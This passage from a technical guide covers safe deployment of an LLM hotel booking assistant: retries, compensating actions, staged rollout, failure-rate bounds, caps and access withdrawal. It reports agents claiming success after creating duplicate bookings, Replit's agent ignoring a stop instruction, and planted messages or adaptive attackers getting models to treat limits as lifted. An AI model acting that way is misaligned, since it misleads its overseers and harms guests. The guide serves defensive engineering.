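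3. If the look-up returns a finished booking, the gateway stops. If it returns an unfinished one, the gateway keeps checking.
4. If Expedia finds no booking after 90 seconds, the gateway sends the booking again with the same reference.
5. If Expedia replies that a booking with this reference already exists, the gateway goes back to looking it up.
6. If the result is still unclear after 30 minutes, the hotel contacts Expedia's support staff.

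About 98% of bookings finish within 30 seconds, but some take up to five minutes. A "not found" reply at 90 seconds can mean either that the booking failed or that Expedia is still processing it, so the look-up alone can't rule out a duplicate. Step 4 is safe only because Expedia refuses a second booking with the same reference, and a developer who generates a new reference for every attempt loses this protection.

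Expedia's sample code allows less time for an unfinished booking than its written instructions do. It limits the number of repeat bookings and passes the case to a person if the booking is still unfinished after 11 minutes. The shorter limit suits the example hotel better because a guest standing at reception at 11 p.m. won't want to wait half an hour.

The reference prevents duplicates only of the booking that carries it, so the guest can still end up with two rooms if the assistant stops waiting and books a different hotel. Even after a sold-out error, Expedia advises waiting 90 seconds and checking for an existing booking before offering the traveller another hotel.

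A failed cancellation needs a look-up too. Expedia tells partners to wait 90 seconds, retrieve the booking by its itinerary number, and repeat the cancellation only if the booking is still active. The arguments listed earlier for the Mews cancel call don't include an idempotency key, so the gateway should read the reservation's state before it repeats the call. A second cancellation can't free the room twice, but it might send the guest another email. The developer can use a demo hotel to check whether it does.

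### When the provider has no key

Some providers offer a look-up but neither accept keys nor refuse duplicates. Li proves that checking cannot make retries completely safe in that case. After a timeout, for example, the request may be lost and never book the room, or it may be slow and go through in an hour. Every look-up during that hour gives the same answer in both cases. Software that eventually books again in the first case will do the same in the second, and if it does so within the hour, the result is two bookings.

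The exception is a provider that guarantees a maximum processing time. The gateway can then wait for that time, plus any delay before new bookings appear in searches, and search once more.

Li measured how often such waiting works and how long it takes. When every slow request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking produced the right result in 99% of runs. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour worked in 84% of runs, which lasted 50 minutes on average. With keys on every write, attached by software, 94% of runs succeeded, in an average of 1.5 minutes.

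A look-up that misses recent bookings can be worse than none. The leading models created duplicates in 28% to 31% of the faulty runs where a look-up existed, but in 13% where they had no way to check the action. Without a look-up, they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened.

The gateway's response to a timeout should therefore depend on the provider:

| What the provider offers | What the gateway does | What can still go wrong |
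|---|---|---|
| An idempotency key | Resends with the same key | The provider has stopped recognising an old key |
| A look-up, and refusal of repeated references | Looks up, then resends with the same reference | Someone starts another booking under a new reference |
| A look-up and a maximum processing time | Waits, looks up, then resends | The provider exceeds its own limit |
| A look-up only | Looks up, then asks staff if it finds nothing | The guest waits while staff phone the hotel |
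| Neither | Asks staff | The same delay |

### Sagas and compensating actions

A task can also fail halfway even when every reply is clear. A transaction would prevent this inside one database, but a long transaction may have to lock the affected records until it finishes, and the example hotel can't lock another company's rooms.

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga as an alternative. A saga divides a long task into short steps that take effect immediately, and pairs each step with a compensating action, which is a later call that offsets the step without erasing that it happened. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, write the steps as T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and their compensating actions as C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the software runs

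Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

so that it reverses the most recent completed step first.

Suppose the example hotel has 120 rooms and 121 reservations for tonight, and the assistant has found a guest a room across town for 190 euros. The free cancellation period for that room has already ended.

| Step | Compensating action | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| T₁: book the overflow room | C₁: cancel it | A fee of up to 190 euros |
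| T₂: cancel the guest's original reservation | C₂: staff restore it in Mews | Payment settings to correct, any cancellation email she has read, and perhaps a new guest in her place |
| T₃: message the guest | None, only a correction | Both messages |

The first two steps succeed, but the message fails. A simple saga would now run C₂ and then C₁. Restoring the reservation would leave the hotel with 121 reservations for 120 rooms again, and cancelling the overflow room would cost it 190 euros.

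If a 120-room hotel deliberately overbooks by one room, cancelling a guest's reservation puts that place back on sale. If a travel site sells it before staff restore the reservation, the hotel ends up with 122 reservations and is two rooms short.

The guest may also have received the message that was reported as failed. If the messaging service timed out after delivering it, she could already be on her way to the other hotel when the saga cancels her room there.

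In this case the hotel should finish the task instead of reversing it. The gateway can retry the message if a duplicate would do little harm, or ask a receptionist to phone the guest. This is a good reason to send a message last, after the bookings it describes are in place. The gateway should also set `SendEmail` to false in the cancel call, so the guest doesn't get a cancellation notice before the message that explains where she will sleep.

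Reversal makes more sense if the guest refuses to move. Staff should first restore her original reservation, and the gateway should cancel the overflow room only after confirming the restoration. If the restoration fails, the guest keeps the room across town.

### Agents with built-in recovery

In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of how these ideas could apply to agents. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the model's code or call beforehand. Their software would let the agent act first if the user could undo the action or knew that the possible damage was limited. For example, it could save a copy of an email before deleting it. For actions that could not be undone, they proposed "damage confinement", such as letting an agent read emails but not send them.

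The example hotel can use the second idea when it limits an overflow booking to 210 euros. Checking afterwards is riskier if staff rely on the agent's own report. In 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so staff need to compare the booking records instead.

Chang and Geng's system, SagaLLM, applies the saga directly to tasks planned by language models. Every operation has a compensating action, and the system records the data involved, the operations performed and the dependencies between them. In a trip with a flight, a hotel and a train, the system would cancel the hotel and train if the flight booking failed. Chang and Geng don't trust a model to find its own mistakes, so separate models, which have less to read, check the plan.

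*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves more of this work to ordinary software. The system logs every tool call an agent makes. When a call fails, it retries the call if the fault seems temporary, then asks a language model for an alternative. If neither works, it goes backwards through the log and runs the compensating actions. The developer can specify these actions, or the tool's MCP description can name them in an added field. Otherwise, a language model works them out.

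Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain agent, an agent whose instructions explained how to recover, and SagaLLM. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded 97% of the time, and the plain agent succeeded 82% of the time. They then added three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention and ran each task three times.

| Added task | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
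|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs while machines fail temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Schedule jobs when machines fail permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Book three flights, the third of which always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The last task most resembles the overbooked night, because the agent has to cancel the first two flights. These runs used Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the stronger GPT-5.4, all four systems failed the flight task in all three runs. Three runs per task are too few to rank the systems with confidence. Perera and colleagues also had to repair SagaLLM's published code before testing it.

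SagaLLM's reliance on a plan made in advance seems to be a weakness. On the task with permanent failures, Perera and colleagues removed its limits, and it made ten new plans, used five million tokens and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions, each of which could be a cancellation or a refund in a hotel.

If RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no lasting effect. Mews has no operation for restoring a cancelled reservation, so on the overbooked night RAC could skip restoring the reservation and still cancel the overflow room, leaving the guest without a bed. A hotel that used RAC would have to make it stop and call staff instead. The hotel would also need to add keys or look-ups, because RAC's published procedure retries a call after a temporary failure without first checking whether the call worked.

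### Choosing the next step when the outcome is unclear

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) concentrate on that check in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*. After an unclear reply, their software lists every situation that fits the evidence. It then considers five kinds of action: look something up, write, wait, compensate or hand over to a person. It rejects any action that would do new harm in even one of those situations, however unlikely.

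For the overflow booking, the software would reject an immediate retry without a key, since the first request might still go through. It would allow a retry with a valid key, but not with one that the provider no longer recognises. It also treats a compensating action as a call that can time out, so if the gateway cancels the overflow room and gets no reply, it has to look up that cancellation before doing anything that depends on it.

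The software's planner safely completed 28 of 37 simulated cases. Three simpler methods under the same safety check, two of them based on fixed rules, also completed 28. The planner incurred 188 units of simulated fees, compared with 192 for one set of fixed rules, but took about 9.5 seconds to choose its actions across all the cases, compared with 0.14 seconds for those rules. For a hotel, these results favour fixed rules, which are easier to read and test.

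Zhu and colleagues had two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, choose the actions in 58 test runs. The models completed nine runs when given only the evidence and 30 when the planner also recommended each next action. The safety check rejected 317 unsafe proposals without the recommendations and 123 with them, so these models would have been a poor choice to run the recovery alone, though larger ones may do better.

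All of these cases were simulated, and the software received a full list of possible outcomes and delays. A hotel doesn't have such a list for its booking company, but it can still follow the main rule of retrying only when a retry would be harmless under every explanation it can't rule out.

### Why restoring an agent can repeat a payment

Many programs that run agents save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state that it can return to after a crash. Like restoring a container from a snapshot, returning to a checkpoint erases the agent's record of any calls it has made since the checkpoint, so it may charge a card a second time.

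An idempotency key helps only if the restarted agent sends the same one. An ordinary program can often repeat its earlier steps exactly, but a language model may write a slightly different request each time, with a new key. The payment company then has no reason to connect the two charges.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with a simulated bank that detected duplicates by their identifiers. The agent made a transfer and then crashed because another service sent it a malformed reply. It paid again in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The researchers used only one model, Qwen3-32B, but they also found reports of repeated tool calls or similar problems in 12 agent frameworks. A payee who also controls a service that the agent calls could cause such crashes deliberately.

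Approvals can be reused in the same way. Suppose a manager approves one refund and the assistant receives a code meant to work once. If an employee restores the assistant to its state before it used the code, the assistant could use it for a different guest's refund. In a simulation of this attack, the reused code worked both times when the server checked only that it was genuine. It failed when the server also kept a list of used codes.

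Zheng and colleagues propose a proxy, ACRFence, which would keep a record of every irreversible call outside the agent. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the record. If a new call had the same purpose as a recorded one, the proxy would return the old reply without sending the call. If the recipient or another important detail had changed, the proxy would block the call until the agent explicitly started a new branch of the task. They haven't built or tested the proxy, and they warn that the model could misjudge a call. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a related fix in the software that saves the checkpoints.

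The example hotel can get much of this protection from ordinary code, because it has only a few kinds of booking. The gateway keeps its own record and writes to it before sending each request:

```python
def book_once(log, api, task, request):
    entry = log.find(task)
    if entry is None:
        entry = log.save(task, request, status="unknown",
                         reference=new_reference())
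    elif entry.request != request:
        return "hold", "Differs from the earlier request"
    elif entry.status == "booked":
        return "done", entry.reply          # sends nothing
    else:
        return look_up_and_recover(entry)
    reply = api.book(request, entry.reference)
    # api.book raises an error unless the booking is confirmed
    log.update(entry, status="booked", reply=reply)
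    return "done", reply
```

The gateway builds `task` from the original reservation and the night, for example "overflow room for R-310, 12 February", so a restarted assistant gets the same entry however the model words its request. The comparison should cover the hotel, guest, dates and price, but ignore free text. If the program crashes after sending the request, the entry is still marked "unknown" and the next attempt starts with a look-up. If the model picks another hotel after the restart, the gateway holds the call.

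The record has to be in a database that the agent's checkpoints don't include. The database should also allow only one entry per task, so that two copies of the agent can't both book a room. Before restoring this database from a backup, the hotel should compare the backup with the bookings at Mews and the booking company, because the backup will lack the most recent ones.

### Who should run a reversal

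Fixed code should run the look-ups, attach the keys and handle the reversals that the hotel can describe completely in advance. One such reversal is cancelling an overflow room before its free-cancellation deadline, because the code has the reference, the deadline and the cost. The developer can then run the same code in the simulator and make each step fail in turn.

The model can suggest another hotel or draft an apology to the guest. It shouldn't decide by itself that a booking has failed or choose which earlier calls to reverse. Anything it proposes should pass through the gateway like any other call.

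A person should take over when an outcome remains unknown, when a reversal would cost more than a set amount, or when it needs the guest's agreement. Zhu and colleagues recommend telling that person which requests the software sent, what it knows to have happened, what remains uncertain, what still needs doing, which actions are allowed and what has been spent. For the overflow room, the gateway could write:

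> I sent a booking for one room tonight at 22:40, reference OV-310-0212, and had no confirmation after 11 minutes. It may still go through, at 190 euros. The guest's original reservation is unchanged, and nobody has messaged her. I recommend calling the booking company with the reference and not booking another hotel until it confirms that this booking has failed.

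## Deciding when the agent may write to the live system

No test can show exactly how the assistant will behave with real guests, so the hotel should give it live access in stages. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government cyber agencies from five countries advise organisations to widen an agent's access and autonomy step by step, and to take both away after failures.

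The agencies also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Changing an arrival time probably qualifies, but cancelling a stay with a 180-euro fee may not. A hotel that followed this advice strictly would keep cancellations at the second stage below, where staff carry them out.

### Four stages for the example hotel

| Stage | What the assistant does | What the hotel measures | What sends it back |
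|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Looks up live records, while the gateway logs the writes it would have made and sends none | How often its writes match what staff did | A write that would have harmed a guest (back to the simulator) |
| Proposing | Shows each write to staff, who carry it out in Mews | Proposals that staff reject or correct, and mistakes that a second person finds among the accepted ones | A wrong guest, stay or amount in more than one proposal in 100 |
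| One room type | Sends its own writes for standard double rooms, through the gateway | Wrong writes, unknown outcomes, complaints, and the time until staff notice a problem | One wrong cancellation or payment |
| Wider use | Adds the other room types one at a time, then other properties | The same, separately for each room type and kind of request | One wrong cancellation or payment |

The limits in the last column are examples. The hotel should write down its own limits before each stage begins, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends for minimum test results. That framework also keeps the measures separate, because a few wrong cancellations could go unnoticed in a combined score if many arrival times were correct.

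Engineers call the first stage shadow mode. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as logging what new software would have done while the existing system stays in control. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests it for high-risk uses of language models. During this stage, the hotel assistant's Mews token should permit only look-ups, so that a misconfigured gateway can't let a write through.

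Shadow mode can't test a whole conversation. If the assistant proposes asking the guest which stay she means, the guest never sees the question, and the receptionist may have asked her something else. The developer can therefore compare only the assistant's first proposed step with what staff did. Staff also make mistakes, so someone has to review each disagreement before counting it against the assistant.

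The second stage has a different weakness because a clean record under human review partly reflects the reviewers' skill. Taneja and Weber (2026) make this point about their own company's approval software in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*. If a receptionist corrects the March cancellation to Friday before carrying it out, Mews contains no error even though the assistant made one. The hotel should therefore count mistakes in the assistant's original proposals. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly warns that close oversight during a pilot can hide problems that appear once people supervise less closely.

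The best published example of a staged release comes from the bank Nubank. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. The first version could only search help articles and transfer customers to a person. Later versions could look up deliveries and order replacement cards. Nubank launched each version on 1% of traffic and then increased the share. The main results cover customer satisfaction and how many customers avoided a human agent, so they are weak evidence about how often the agent ordered a card wrongly.

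A hotel makes too few writes to copy the 1%. At 40 writes a day, the assistant would make one live write every two and a half days and take about two years to reach 300. Limiting live writes to one room type instead gives the hotel useful numbers much sooner. If standard doubles account for a third of the writes, the assistant makes about 400 live writes a month. The gateway can enforce the limit because each Mews reservation includes an identifier for the requested room type.

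*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds two requirements for a limited release. Somebody must have explicit authority to stop the release, and the agent must not change during it, because the earlier tests would then have been run on a different agent. An assistant that gets a new model, prompt or tool should therefore go back to the simulator and then to the first stage. The assistant should also start with read-only access at a new property, because staff and policies differ there.

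### What 300 clean test runs prove

Suppose the assistant completes 300 independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

After 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1%, though it may be far lower. If each run represents one write, a 1% rate would mean four failures in a month of 400 writes, and 12 a month once the assistant handles all room types. A manager who hears "no failures in 300 tests" may not expect that many.

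Smaller samples prove very little. After ten clean approvals, the upper bound is still 25.9%, according to Taneja and Weber.

The developer needs about 1,200 runs without a failure to lower the bound to one failure in 400 writes. At the τ²-bench prices given earlier, the runs would cost about $174, so the main difficulty is writing enough different tests.

Each failure raises the number of runs needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control software in simulation, requires 45 runs without a failure to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. With one failure it requires 77 runs, and with two it requires 105. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the hotel's 1% limit, the same method requires 299 runs with no failures, 473 with one and 628 with two. These totals apply only if the developer fixes the number of runs in advance and doesn't change the agent during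 testing.

The developer also can't keep rerunning the tests until a clean set appears. An assistant that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 runs by luck in about one set out of 20. If the developer repairs the assistant after a failure, the count should start again, preferably with new tests.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for developers who want to check results as they arrive. The method gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, and the bound stays valid however often the developer checks it.

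The older and simpler Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next session brings a new type of failure. It divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 300 shadow sessions produced three such types, the chance is about 1%. This doesn't include failures of a known type, which the developer has to fix or count separately.

The basic version of the new method assumes that test sessions are independent and resemble live use. Real messages from the shadow stage resemble live use more closely than invented ones do. Li, Hays and colleagues tried the method on artificial data and recorded coding sessions, so its performance on hotel requests is unknown.

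### Why similar tests count for less

The calculation for 300 runs assumes that each run provides new information. Running 30 tests ten times each provides less new information than running 300 different tests, because an assistant that handles a test correctly once will probably do so again. The nine repeats of each test help measure consistency, as pass^k does, but reveal little about requests the 30 tests leave out.

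*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses a standard correction for this. If each test has m runs whose results have correlation ρ, the developer divides the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The table applies the correction to 30 tests with ten runs each and no failures.

| Correlation between runs of the same test | Equivalent independent runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 400 writes at that rate |
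|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 4 |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% | 21 |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 38 |

The developer can't estimate the correlation from a clean set, because every result is the same. The cautious choice is the last row, which counts each test once. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) similarly says that each group of related questions acts as a single observation when the results within it are perfectly correlated.

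Tests that differ only in the guest's name or dates aren't independent. Three hundred versions of "please cancel Friday" don't test how the agent handles wedding groups, closed bills or overbooked nights.

### Why the bound doesn't cover an attacker

The bound applies only to requests that resemble the tests and arrive more or less at random. An attacker searches for a wording that works, and that wording may never appear in 300 ordinary messages.

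Adding 300 known attacks to the tests helps only against similar attacks, not against an attacker who adapts. The hotel should have testers change their attempts after each refusal, and it should report those results separately from the failure rate for ordinary guests. It also needs limits on the agent that still apply when an attack succeeds.

### Limiting how much one fault can change

Without a cap, one call to Mews can cancel 1,000 reservations. If they are worth 300 euros each, that call puts 300,000 euros of bookings at risk.

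The gateway already limits a guest's request to one reservation. Suppose it allows staff requests to cancel up to three, for a family with three rooms, and accepts no more than ten cancel calls an hour. If the hotel needs two hours to notice a fault and stop the assistant, the most it can cancel is:

3 reservations × 10 calls × 2 hours = 60 reservations, worth 18,000 euros

This figure is the value of the bookings, not the expected loss. Staff may be able to restore many of them, but the figure excludes the cost of finding rooms for guests who arrive to a full hotel.

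Detection time matters as much as the caps. If the fault begins at 11 p.m. and nobody looks until 7 a.m., the same caps allow 240 cancellations, worth 72,000 euros. A daily cap of 20 would reduce this to 6,000 euros. The assistant normally handles about ten cancellations a day, so if requests arrived at random, there would be more than 20 on only about one day in 600. A storm that closes the airport could easily bring 50, and staff would have to take over or raise the cap for a few hours.

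The hourly limit should apply to any 60-minute period, not to each hour on the clock. If the limit were 30 cancellations per clock hour, a fault that started at 9:59 could use three hours' allowances and cancel 90 reservations before 11:59. Applying the same limit to any 60 minutes would hold the total to 60.

The caps have to be in the gateway because a model may ignore an instruction, as Replit's agent did when its user told it to stop making changes. A planted message could also lead the model to treat the limit as lifted. Even a model that follows the instruction can't count calls reliably, because it has no access to calls from other conversations and loses its own record when someone restores it from a checkpoint. The agencies also recommend constraints that agents cannot override.

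The gateway could apply the three caps like this:

```python
def allow_cancellation(db, ids, now):
    with db.exclusive_lock():
        calls = db.count_cancel_calls(since=now - HOUR)
        total = db.count_reservations(since=now - DAY)
        if len(ids) > 3 or calls >= 10 or total + len(ids) > 20:
            return False
        db.record_attempt(ids, now)
        return True
```

The lock prevents two copies of the assistant from both using the last action a cap allows. The code counts attempts, because a call that timed out may still have cancelled a room. If the database is unavailable, the function raises an error and the gateway sends nothing. Refunds need a similar cap in euros, and shortened stays should count as cancellations.

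### Comparing the agent's log with the PMS

A success reply doesn't prove that the right change happened. In *From Proposal to Verified Effect*, Creadore (2026) treats a call as verified only after a separate lookup confirms its effect. His preprint describes his own product and doesn't show that this makes agents safer in live use, but the check takes little effort for a hotel.

Every day, a program outside the agent should fetch all reservations that changed since its last run and compare them with the gateway's log. Mews lets software filter reservations by the time of their last update, and returns each one's state, cancellation time and the profile of the user who updated it. The program should look for two kinds of mismatch:

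- The log contains a successful write, but Mews doesn't show the change. The write may have failed, or someone may have reversed it.
- Mews shows a change under the assistant's profile, but the log has no matching call. Someone may have used the token without going through the gateway.

The developer should first use a demo hotel to check which profile appears after the assistant makes a change. A receptionist's later edit may replace that profile, so the program should also look for cancellations that have no explanation in the log or from staff.

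The developer should also use the current version of the Mews look-up and check that a cancelled test reservation appears in the results. The older version returns only confirmed, started and processed reservations unless the request names particular reservations or states, so a comparison built on it could miss every cancellation.

A daily comparison is too infrequent to support the two-hour figure. The call and hourly caps alone would allow 720 cancellations over 24 hours. The hotel can run the same program every hour and keep the daily run as a full check.

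The comparison also misses a wrong write that the gateway logged correctly. If the assistant cancels the March booking instead of the Friday one, the log and Mews will still match, so someone has to check the change against the guest's message. In the third stage there are about 13 writes a day, so staff can review all of them. In wider use they could review every cancellation and a random sample of the other writes.

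### Alarms and withdrawing the agent's access

Some events should automatically stop all of the assistant's writes until a person restarts them. These include a change missing from the log, the assistant reaching a cap, and an hourly comparison not finishing on time. Without the last trigger, a crashed comparison program would look the same as a day without problems. Each automatic stop should also ring a phone that somebody answers at night.

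If staff suspect a serious fault, they should withdraw the assistant's access in this order:

1. Revoke the assistant's session tokens at the Mews and booking tool services, which the hotel controls itself.
2. Delete the calls waiting in the gateway, including approved ones.
3. Revoke the assistant's own Mews token and booking key.
4. Send a harmless look-up with each old credential and confirm that it fails.
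5. Look up every call with an unknown outcome, and pass guests' messages to reception.

The comparison program needs its own read-only token, or step 3 will also cut off the data that staff need to find the damage. Requests that have already reached Mews may still take effect, so step 5 comes last.

The agencies recommend testing incident plans regularly and using credentials that expire when a job ends. If session tokens last only 15 minutes and the hotel stops issuing new ones, the assistant soon loses access even if step 1 goes wrong.

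Staff should rehearse withdrawing the assistant's write access with a demo hotel, then once with the live system at a quiet time, and the rehearsals should include a night shift. The exposure calculation should include the time withdrawal takes. If the two hours covered only noticing the fault, and withdrawal takes another 30 minutes, the per-call and hourly caps allow 90 cancellations instead of 60, because the assistant can send another ten calls as soon as the third hour begins.

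### Acceptance list

Before the assistant sends its first live write, the person responsible for the release should have seen the following evidence.

| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant can use only the operations it needs | Mews's list of the live token's permissions, and a log of the broker refusing a forbidden request |
| Ordinary requests rarely cause harm | Full database comparisons from at least 300 different tests, with no harmful change and one unchanged version of the agent |
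| The hotel knows how the assistant responds to attacks | A separate report from testers who adapted their attempts, with every harmful call listed |
| A timeout doesn't create a second booking | Simulator logs in which each step timed out, both before and after it took effect |
| The caps hold | A demo-hotel log in which two copies of the assistant call at once and the gateway refuses the call above the cap |
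| The comparison finds unlogged changes | An alarm within an hour of a change that the developer made in a demo hotel without using the gateway |
| Somebody can stop the assistant at any hour | A rota with a named person for each shift, and the time at which that person answered a test alarm at night |
| Withdrawal works | A timed record of the latest rehearsal, ending with a refused look-up for each credential |
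| The earlier stages went well enough | Results from the reading and proposing stages, beside limits that the hotel wrote down before they began |
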